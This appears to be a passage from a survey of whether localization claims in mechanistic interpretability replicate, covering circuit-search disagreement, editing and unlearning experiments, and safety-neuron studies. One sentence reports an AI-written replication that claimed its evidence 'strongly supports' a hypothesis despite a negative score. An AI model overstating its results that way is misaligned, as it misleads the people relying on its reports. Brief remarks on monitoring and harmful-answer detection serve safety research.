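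The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of only 4%, and differences in size also explain much of this low overlap. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 0.1%. By Mahale's counts, 47% of all pairs differed in size by a factor of at least 25, so their overlap could not have exceeded 4%.

### What remains when some choices are fixed

Mahale also recalculated the flip rate for pairs of analyses that had something in common:

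| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same measure of circuit quality | 59.4% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Same prompt format | 72.3% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same circuit size, with statements about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, with statements about layers only | 38.2% |

The last two rows are the fairest test of localization. Circuits from the search match each other more than random circuits do, so the search finds something about the model. But more than a quarter of the pairs of circuits still differ in which layers matter.

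The 27.1% probably understates disagreement for small circuits, because it averages over all sizes and pairs of circuits with 5,000 edges or more never led to different statements. Among 10-edge circuits, which are closer to what most localization claims describe, 45% of pairs led to different statements, compared with 73% for random circuits.

Fixing the prompt format made almost no difference, but two formats are too few to show that wording is unimportant. Wording mattered much more in Wu and colleagues' comparison of templates.

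Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits did the same job in their copying task. Mahale tested for this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right, and concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. The pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits of the same accuracy would show nearly all of this agreement by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

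That answers the objection only in part, because many of the circuits barely worked. At the least accurate circuit sizes, accuracy was about 51%, close to guessing between two names. Two circuits that are nearly guessing will disagree at random, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether two good circuits would do the same job. More than half of the 7,561 analyses judged circuits by comprehensiveness, roughly how much damage removing the circuit does. Only 13 of 3,960 circuits failed on that measure, whereas 78% failed on a measure of sufficiency. Some of the small circuits may therefore be necessary for the behaviour without being able to produce it.

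The grid also gives every combination equal weight. In practice, analysts tend to use the same popular tools with their default settings, so they might agree more often than these figures suggest, though agreement that comes from shared defaults would not show that their findings are correct. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but had not run the replication by August 2026.

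### Could a company file such a finding with a regulator?

Mahale is interested in agreement between analysts because of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. The passages Mahale quotes don't mention circuits, but a company might offer a circuit as evidence of how its system works. If it does, a second analyst should be able to reach a compatible conclusion.

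Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a finding is stable enough to file:

a finding is filable at tolerance α if the most common statement's share of the analyses is at least 1 − α

At a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% of reasonable analyses must give the same statement. In this study, only 41.1% gave the most common statement, far below the 80% needed at the loosest tolerance Mahale considered. A simplified version for people affected by a decision had only two possible statements, and its most common statement was also below that threshold, at 72.9%.

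The rule spares the regulator from deciding which method is correct. The company must list the reasonable options, cite a source for each, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report how often the analyses agree. But a company could pass by listing only options that it knows will agree. Because the rule measures only consistency, a false finding could also pass if every listed method shares the same flaw.

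### The same settings with different data

Analysts who use identical settings can still get different circuits if their prompts differ. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance as an average that researchers estimate from a sample of prompts. When they measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average. When they used a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

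Small errors in the estimates matter because the search must either keep or drop each edge. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and both vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15. If their effects vary independently, an analyst who averages over 100 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 32% of the time, and will then keep the weaker edge if the circuit has room for only one.

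Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and compared the results when the data changed:

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the original examples at random (bootstrap) | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generating new examples of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
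| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Redrawing the same examples changed the circuits more than new examples did. This may be because a bootstrap sample repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information than a fresh sample of the same size. The paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks, so its average is not directly comparable with the others.

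These results are consistent with the tiny effect of the prompt sample in Mahale's study, because Mahale's statements record only the layers and the size. An analyst's list of edges can change a good deal while most of the edges stay in the same part of the network.

Changing the method had a larger effect on some tasks. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. One version of the search returned 28 edges and another returned 10, and only three edges were in both. Yet the two circuits matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of prompts. The circuits also differed on the "John gave a drink to" task, but that comparison is less informative because all of them disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

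Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds a tentative threshold of 0.8. *CIRCUS* (2026) applies a similar approach to analysts' choices. It runs many configurations and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear.

### When more data would not settle the question

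Larger samples and better methods would remove disagreement caused only by noisy estimates, but not disagreement caused by non-identifiability, where several explanations fit all possible evidence equally well. In the invented French example from the first section, no number of prompts could show which ten of the 25 identical neurons are the right ones. Méloux and colleagues measured instability, which they note is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

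More direct evidence comes from tiny networks trained on logical functions, where researchers can check every possible explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study that did this and found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's causal structure.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task. They first trained an on/off switch for each edge to find a small circuit that could do the task with every other edge set to zero. They repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. On the "John gave a drink to" task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the model. Both were right on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges, compared with about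 46 for two random sets of the same sizes.

Eight other task sets gave similar results, with overlaps between 5% and 11%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit search finds one of many workable mechanisms.

Their explanation is that a model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges, and different sets of numbers can have the same sum. Suppose five edges contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the right answer, and the model needs a total above 4. The first edge alone contributes 5, as do the second and fifth together, and the third and fourth together. Each of these sets is a sufficient "circuit", and no two share an edge. The more edges a model has, the more such sets there are. The researchers prove that rival circuits with little overlap exist under certain assumptions, including that contributions add up roughly linearly.

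The experiments are strong evidence against unique localization at the level of edges, but the two circuits do not produce the answer independently. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The second circuit evidently relies on some of the 96 edges the two share, at least while the rest of the model is running.

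Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of 20 searches with the overlap penalty, 11 appeared in all 20. This share (0.15%), which Chen and colleagues emphasise, would be small even if the circuits were fairly similar. If each search picked a random half of 2,000 useful edges, any two circuits would share about a third of their combined edges, but almost certainly no edge would appear in all 20. On their own, the 11 recurring edges achieved over 90% accuracy, and a subset of three reached 86.7%.

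Those three edges run from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When the researchers barred the search from using all three, it failed to find a good circuit for the whole task. It succeeded when they ran it separately for each order of the two names in the prompt.

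So the three-edge core may partly result from mixing two kinds of prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit identified from an equal mixture of two tasks worked on both, while a circuit identified from either task alone did not. A circuit may therefore combine separate mechanisms even if it reproduces a behaviour well.

Stricter requirements may reduce the number of competing circuits. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 0.06 when each circuit only had to choose the right name, and by 0.34 when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. They suspect that the stricter requirement keeps edges irrelevant to the task. But a claim about how the model works should arguably explain more than which of two names it ranks higher.

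### Rerunning whole studies

A rerun can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as missing code or a conclusion the results don't support. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to check 30 interpretability projects. Ten were AI-written replications of known results, ten were AI-written studies of open questions, and ten were written by people, including the ROME editing method and Gurnee and colleagues' study of universal neurons.

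The agents ran the code, repeated the experiments without seeing the original report and filled in a checklist. They did this three times, and a project passed an item only if it passed all three times. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item.

Over 90% of the 30 projects failed, but this does not mean that 90% of the findings were false. On average, projects passed 75% to 79% of the items, depending on the group. The items included whether each block of code ran without an error and whether any code was redundant. Numbers had to match the original to within 5%, so one project failed because a correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.72, a better result than the one reported.

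Some faults were serious. An AI-written replication of the "John gave a drink to" circuit concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. All 20 AI-written projects and four of the ten human ones failed the item on reporting statistical uncertainty.

The generalization test was much easier. A finding could pass if it held for a single example on a new model and another on new data, and the agents had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. Bai and colleagues report that human experts sometimes considered these checks too shallow. The agents agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items, found 67 of the 87 faults the experts had identified, and reported 51 that the experts had not.

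In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the main claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and had them design and run their own tests. Three human experts scored the work. The researchers' own system, also called Mechanist, averaged between 83% and 92% on data, design, execution and analysis.

These scores measure how well the system carried out the research, not how many of the 16 claims held up. A system could earn credit for a result that contradicted the original paper if it explained the difference plausibly. Quality also varied by topic, averaging only 67% on safety papers. Some differences between systems came from their methods. One experiment called for a particular way of steering a model, but Claude Code used another, so a failure there would have been weak evidence against the original claim.

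*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes a team that would reimplement AI safety papers from scratch, then look for undocumented limitations and effects that appear in only one family of models. The founder expects most papers to hold up with at most a few minor problems, and warns that a replication can fail because the replicator made a mistake. The team would cover AI safety research in general, so localization claims would be only part of its work.

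### Has anyone measured a replication rate?

*RECLAIM* (2026) cites an effort by Raff that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) from across machine learning without using the original code. In *RECLAIM*'s own tests, the strongest AI agent reproduced 41% of papers when the code, data and trained models were all available, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when there was no code. The agent's limitations may account for many of those failures.

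None of these figures is a replication rate for localization claims, and no rate from a representative sample seems to exist. Researchers choose claims to retest for reasons that affect the result. The planned safety team, for example, intends to favour papers that are influential, that other work depends on, and that seem unlikely to replicate. A replication rate based on those papers would probably make the field look worse than it is. To reduce this bias, the team is considering letting the community vote on which papers to retest.

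The choice of which claims to retest can greatly change the replication rate. Suppose 60 of 100 published claims would hold up. If researchers are three times as likely to retest a weak claim as a sound one, only 60/(60 + 3 × 40), or 33%, of the retested claims will hold up on average. If they are three times as likely to retest a sound claim, perhaps because it is well known and has good code, 82% will.

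Bai and colleagues chose well-established results with documented answers for their ten replication tasks, so the claims being tested are probably mostly sound. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in social science, criticises earlier benchmarks for including only findings that replicate, because such benchmarks cannot show whether an agent would notice a finding that doesn't.

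Studies also reuse the same few examples. Mahale, Méloux and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues all used the "John gave a drink to" task, mostly in GPT-2. Counting their results as four separate claims would give one old model and one artificial task far too much weight. To get a representative count, a researcher would list all localization claims published in some period, draw a random sample, and define success before running any tests.

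## Does knowing where a behaviour is located help to change it?

Researchers often support a localization claim by editing the parts of a model that seem responsible for a behaviour and treating a change in the behaviour as evidence that they found the right place. Later studies found that edits to other parts often work just as well, so a successful edit is weak evidence of location. Knowing where a behaviour is located is also an unreliable guide to the best place to edit, although precise targeting may help when the goal is to remove information permanently.

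### Do edits work best where a fact seems to be stored?

Dai and colleagues reasoned this way about knowledge neurons when they rewrote the neurons' output vectors and found that some facts changed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that such an experiment does not show whether edits work better where the evidence of location is stronger, or whether an edit somewhere else would have had the same effect.

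They tested this mainly with ROME, the method for rewriting facts that Niu and colleagues later examined. ROME's designers chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of the right answer. In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
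3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks at one token, and see how far the probability recovers.

tracing effect = (p after copying − p with noise) / (p originally − p with noise)

If copying raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.50, the tracing effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 0.54. A large effect suggests that those blocks carry information about the fact.

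Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the model GPT-J already knew and calculated the tracing effect at each layer. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing nine different layers in turn, and measured how well each edit worked:

rewrite score = (p of the false answer after the edit − p before it) / (1 − p before it)

If the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it, rewrite scores should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

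ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain and made this a hard test. The layer's apparent importance probably comes mostly from failures at the last layer.

The wider experiments are more convincing. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest for an artificial goal, making the model give the right answer to the same noisy prompt that tracing uses. Results were similar for GPT2-XL, for a second dataset and for a localization method based on zeroing.

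They propose that this happens because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Causal tracing measures where a model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" argues that this is a different question from where an edit would work best, but it does not conclude that tracing is useless. For instance, tracing helped to reveal the importance of the subject's last token, and the editing method ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

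### Random attention heads can work as well

Truthfulness seemed to be a better case for localization. Editing 16 attention heads with a method called inference-time intervention had made a model more truthful, and editing every head worked no better. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) first strengthened this evidence by comparing the 16 heads with random ones, then showed that the result depended on the type of edit.

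They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following the original method, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The standard edit then adds a fixed vector to the output of each selected head. The vector points from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones.

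The researchers scored the edited model's answers by multiplying average truthfulness by average informativeness, so a model could not score well by giving noncommittal answers. Editing the 16 located heads produced clearly higher scores than editing random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many random sets had no noticeable effect.

But this comparison put the random heads at a disadvantage. The method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the edit. If a head's activations barely differ between true and false answers, its probe is inaccurate and its edit vector is mostly noise. Editing that head could then fail even if a different edit to it would have worked.

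A claim that one place matters more than another should therefore compare the best available edit at each place. Wang and Veitch found these edits by training. They gave the model pairs of true and false answers and adjusted the edit to make the true ones more likely relative to the false ones:

standard edit: head's output + strength × fixed vector

optimised edit: head's output + (a · o) × b

Here *o* is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, and both *a* and *b* are learned in training. The edit adds the vector *b*, scaled by *a · o* on each token. To confine the edit to certain heads, the researchers set *b* to zero for all the others.

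With optimised edits, the 16 located heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Many of the random sets did too, including some that had looked irrelevant under the standard edit. Wang and Veitch then sampled 24 single heads at random and found five that each matched full fine-tuning. None of the five had an accurate probe. If the same share held across the model, about 200 heads would each match full fine-tuning, though a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error.

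The located heads kept only one advantage, in a multiple-choice test where optimised edits to them were slightly better at making the model favour true answers. The test measures the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may play a special role in what the model "knows", but they do not consider the result rigorous evidence of that.

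The edits were also less confined than the phrase "a single head" suggests. Only *b* was restricted, so an edit that wrote through one random head could still use information from every other head in that layer. The experiment shows that edits can succeed through many different heads, but a random head may not contain all the information the edit needs.

### Changing a behaviour or finding its normal cause

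One could object that an optimised edit can't show where a behaviour is located, because training can make a part of the model do something it didn't do before. In the invented French example from the first section, the margin in favour of a French answer is −4 on an English question. If a researcher trained an unrelated neuron to add 5, the margin would become 1 and the model would answer English questions in French, even though that neuron plays no part in how the model normally chooses a language.

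This objection is right that the success of edits to random heads does not prove truthfulness has no normal location in Alpaca-7B, because changing a behaviour is different from finding its normal cause. But if an edit can succeed at heads that normally play no part in a behaviour, then its success at the located heads does not show that they normally play a part in truthfulness either.

The standard edit stays closer to what the heads normally do, since it moves their activations in a direction that already separates true answers from false ones. Its success may therefore be better evidence of what normally causes the behaviour, but only if we account for the noisier vectors in random heads. Methods such as ablation and patching, which remove or swap a part's existing activations, are better tests of its normal role, despite their problems.

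A developer who only wants more truthful answers can edit whichever heads work, but monitoring truthfulness by watching 16 heads requires a much stronger result. Wang and Veitch argue that the location must be unique, or at least necessary, for monitoring, because otherwise a change elsewhere in the model could alter its truthfulness without showing up in those heads.

### Removing knowledge from a known place

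Unlearning methods try to remove particular information from a trained model without damaging the rest. Many first locate the information, then change only that part of the model. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps, using 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Two models had to forget 10% of them and retain the rest.

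In one study, researchers used three localization methods to each select the top 10% of neurons, then ran the same unlearning procedure on the selected neurons' output vectors. Running it on a random 10% gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods. The gap was small in Llama 3.1 8B (0.529 for random neurons, 0.525 for the best method) and larger in OLMo 2 7B (0.582 and 0.542).

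The localization methods might have missed the right neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on the material to retain. They then taught it the material to forget while allowing only a random 10% of output vectors to change, so they knew which vectors stored it. They then ran unlearning either on those vectors or on a different random 10%.

Knowing the right vectors made no clear difference. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the trade-off, the true location did better than the random one in nine of 16 comparisons and worse in seven, with every p-value above 0.3. Five random seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up.

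Lee and colleagues then targeted the MLP blocks more directly, training each block's output to match that of the model that had never learned the material. Changing the random vectors achieved this about as well as changing the true ones. So other neurons can compensate for the planted neurons' contribution, even when the true vectors are left unchanged.

The information may therefore still be in the model. A model can stop giving an answer because it has lost the information or because something now suppresses it, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the answers back.

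In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a test of localization methods by planting synthetic personal data, such as email addresses and driving licence numbers, in known weights of two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They could not use an existing localization method to define the right answer, because the test would then only measure agreement with that method.

The researchers divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights eligible for masking. When a training text contained data about someone in a group, they set the gradient to zero outside that group's 5%, so the text changed only those weights. Ordinary text updated all the weights, so the model kept its general abilities. The researchers used three groups as the people to forget and the other three as the people to retain.

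After unlearning, they scored each weight by how much it had changed or how far the change had reversed the original learning. The localization score is the AUROC for separating the weights that held the forgotten data from all the others, and each method got credit for whichever way of scoring suited it best. The researchers also tested an oracle, a simple method to which they gave the true location. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

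| Method | Localization score | Answer tokens still right, people to forget | Answer tokens still right, people to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

SimNPO, the best of the ordinary methods, removed most of the data but changed the right weights hardly more than other weights. AlphaEdit and MemFlex are designed to target particular parts of a model, but they scored no better than guessing. The oracle's high score is expected because the researchers let it change only the right weights.

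Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the data would resurface by giving each model a little more training on other people's details. They then prompted it up to 200 times about each of 100 people whose details it was supposed to have forgotten, and counted how many people's details leaked at least once. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses in both models, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. SimNPO did as well as the oracle on phone and licence numbers, so precise targeting was not always necessary.

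The oracle also did much less collateral damage than SimNPO in the larger model. SimNPO lowered that model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5.

These results look more favourable to localization than those of Lee and colleagues, but part of the oracle's advantage may come from its algorithm rather than the location. Lee and colleagues ran the same algorithm in the right and wrong places, whereas Boglioni and colleagues compared the oracle with different algorithms. A fairer test would run the oracle's algorithm on an equally large random set of weights and repeat the attempts to recover the data.

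The arrangement of the planted data may matter too. In LACUNA, information about the people to retain was stored in separate weights, which the oracle could not change. In the earlier study, training on the retained material had changed the whole model, including the vectors that later learned the material to forget. Editing the right weights is likely to be safer when they don't also store something important.

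Neither study shows that ordinary training stores information this way. In both, the researchers chose the locations at random and forced the model to use them, whereas a model trained normally may spread the same information much more widely. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that their models memorised too little to be useful when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine it to known weights so that they wouldn't have to find it later.

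### Located parts can move during training

A correct location can also go out of date, because fine-tuning can change what a neuron or head does. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B by repeating a circuit search throughout fine-tuning. They measured the total change in the importance of every connection:

circuit distance = sum over connections of |importance now − importance at the start|

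Circuits changed substantially even on a gendered-pronoun task that the model already performed with over 85% accuracy. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP blocks. Some of the measured change may be sampling noise, which Méloux and colleagues found in circuit searches. But the difference between attention and MLP connections fits Yona and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning left most of the neurons they had linked to people and places unchanged.

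The researchers then tested whether a circuit found before training was a useful guide to which parts to train. They compared three ways of teaching Mistral-7B arithmetic while preserving its performance on science questions: updating the whole model, updating 800 weight matrices from the circuit, and updating 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. Both restricted versions beat full training, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random selection. The benefit seemed to come from training fewer parts.

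Chen and colleagues attribute this to drift. The search finds the parts that matter at the start, and freezing everything else can prevent the model from using parts that would have mattered later. As a check, they fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit afterwards, and used that circuit to choose which parts of the original model to train. This worked considerably better, which supports their explanation. The method isn't practical, though, because it requires completing the training that localization was supposed to guide.

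They also argue that localization seems more useful for knowledge than for skills because knowledge depends more on MLP blocks, which drift less. The evidence for this is thin. Located parts did better than random ones by 2.0 percentage points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention when the task was to forget hazardous biology. The advantages were 0.3 and 0.8 points when the task was to forget how to continue a repeated pattern.

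### How to choose where to intervene

Even an accurate and current location may be the wrong place to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B synthetic facts by training known sets of parameters, either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter (small extra matrices trained while the original weights stay fixed). Their localization method identified where the facts were with an AUROC of 0.981.

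They then tried to remove 36 facts by changing one set of parameters or the other. Changing the set that held the fact worked better for only 17 of them, about what chance would give. Changing the adapter worked better for 35. Always changing the adapter would therefore have worked far better than locating each fact perfectly and intervening there.

The best place to update a model also depends on the unlearning method. Qian and colleagues developed a score that predicts how much forgetting and damage would result from updating each group of parameters. When they used it to choose equally large sets for two closely related unlearning methods, the sets had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.143.

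On a version of the fictitious-author test, choosing parameters by this score and adjusting the choice during training did slightly better than choosing at random, by 0.005 with one unlearning method and 0.007 with another on the researchers' measure. Seven of the nine other selection methods did worse than random, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' result. However, with a third unlearning method on the LACUNA data, several older selection methods had better average results than the new one.

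Knowing where a behaviour is located sometimes helps to change it. *GROM* (2026) used an attribution method to choose which layers to edit for unlearning, and the chosen layers beat a random set of the same size on all four benchmarks. The smallest margin was 0.042, while on another benchmark the random version collapsed completely. The comparison used only one random set, so some of the difference may be due to an unlucky draw. Editing the earliest layers instead destroyed the model's general usefulness, so the rough depth of an edit can matter even when the exact parts edited do not.

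Another factor is how much the model's representations of the target overlap with its representations of everything else. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on Wikipedia, varying how separate knowledge of biology was from other knowledge. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. During part of the training, biology articles could update only those parts, and the model processed some of the other articles without them. The longer this phase lasted, the more the model's representations of biology differed from those of other subjects.

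The researchers then used three standard unlearning methods to make each model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the least separated model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third. The training also concentrated biology in the reserved parts, so it may have changed where that knowledge was located as well as how separate it was. But the unlearning methods did not use the location of those parts, so the models became easier to edit without that information.

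## Do claims about safety neurons and safety regions replicate?

Several research groups have reported that a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, depends on a small share of its neurons or weights. Some of these findings are stable. For example, one search found nearly the same neurons when only the random seed of the safety training changed. But searches that start from different sets of harmful prompts agree much less, especially after researchers discard the parts that also matter for harmless requests. Neurons can still help detect or steer unsafe behaviour, because neither use requires the behaviour to be located in one place.

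### Do 5% of neurons account for safety?

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training. The researchers taught Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then trained them to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. The training only rescaled neurons' activations, so each neuron kept its weights and index, and the researchers could compare it directly between the two versions.

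They ran both versions on the same prompts and answers and gave each neuron a score:

change score = √(average over answer tokens of (activation before safety training − activation after it)²)

If a neuron's activation differs by 1, −1, 3 and 5 on four tokens, its score is √(36/4), or 3. Squaring the differences stops increases and decreases from cancelling out.

The researchers labeled the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons as safety neurons. These made up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. To test their influence, the researchers patched activations between models rather than between prompts. At each token, they copied the safety neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the earlier version, which then generated the next token, until the answer was complete. A separate model then scored the answers for harm, with lower scores for safer answers.

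Chen and colleagues report that patching recovered over 90% of the safety-trained models' performance, but the figure depends on the calculation. On one benchmark, Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, −12.6 with patching and −13.6 after safety training. The patched score is 93% of the final one, yet patching closed only 4.4 points of a 5.4-point gap, or 81%. The share of the gap is the better measure, because Gemma already scored −8.2 without the safety training. On the four benchmarks in the paper, patching closed these shares:

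| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The search used no prompts from these benchmarks, so the effect carries over well to new prompts. Patching 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

That comparison favours the safety neurons, though. The search picks the neurons that safety training changed most, and patching then copies those changes. Random neurons changed less, so copying their activations could have made little difference. A stricter control would use other neurons whose activations had changed by the same total amount. The experiment also tests only whether these neurons are sufficient for safe behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a safety-trained model would become unsafe without them.

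### Stable between seeds but shared with helpfulness

Chen and colleagues repeated both stages of training with five random seeds, and the resulting sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. Two sets of 20,000 neurons that share 95% of their members have a Jaccard overlap of 0.90, about twice the average that Vaddi and Vaddi found for hallucination neurons.

However, all five runs started from the same pretrained model, and the training could only rescale existing neurons. This makes the test much easier to pass than one comparing models trained separately from scratch. Developers usually update all of a model's weights, and the researchers say they don't know how that would affect the result.

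The safety neurons were not specific to safety. When the researchers trained models to be more helpful and ran the same search, the ranking of neurons was similar to the one for safety, and about 15,000 neurons were on both lists. Rankings for reasoning and for extracting information were much less similar.

Patching activations from the helpful version of Llama into these shared neurons raised the safety-trained version's helpfulness score by 9.3 points but worsened its harm score by 9.7. Patching in the other direction improved the harm score by 12.9 points and lowered helpfulness by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that helpfulness and safety require different activations from the same neurons, which would explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that can accompany safety training.

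The neurons' output vectors did not suggest a connection with safety either. Some of the top ones in Llama promoted words about food, while others promoted conjunctions or closing brackets. The researchers had identified which neurons influence safety in these models, but not how they do it.

They also built a detector that uses the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the prompt's last token to predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be harmful. After training on one benchmark, it averaged 79.4% accuracy on the others. This is useful evidence that these neurons can help predict harmful answers, but it does not show that they do so better than other neurons. In the medical hallucination study described earlier, random sets of only about 300 neurons worked as well as selected sets of the same size.

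### Do different harmful prompts lead to the same region?

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (February 2026), Li, Su and colleagues tested whether four published methods would find the same "safety region" from different data. They argue that a meaningful safety region should meet three conditions: changing it changes the model's safety, changing it leaves other abilities intact, and different sets of harmful prompts lead to the same region. Earlier studies had mostly tested the first two.

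The methods look for regions of different kinds:

- **SNIP and Wanda**, which the researchers count as one method with two scoring rules, rank individual weights by how much they affect the model's loss or its output on harmful requests.
- **SafeNeuron** looks for rows and columns of weight matrices that matter for every harmful request in a dataset. Its designers call these neurons, although some are in attention blocks.
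- **NLSR** looks for important weights in a LoRA adapter trained for safety.
- **SafeLayer** looks for a run of consecutive layers in the middle of the model.

For each of the first three methods, Li and colleagues used the original dataset and nine new ones of the same size, with 128 to 2,000 examples in each. They then measured the overlap of all ten regions at once:

overlap = parts found with all ten datasets / parts found with any of them

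Measuring overlap across all searches at once is much stricter than comparing two regions at a time. Suppose each of ten searches returns 100 parts, of which 90 are always the same and ten are unique to that search. Any two searches share 90 of 110 parts, an overlap of 0.82. All ten searches share 90 of 190 parts, an overlap of 0.47.

The researchers also ran each search on harmless instructions and removed the resulting "utility region" from every safety region. The table shows the range of overlaps across models and settings.

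| Method | Models | Overlap | Overlap without the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Same as SNIP | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

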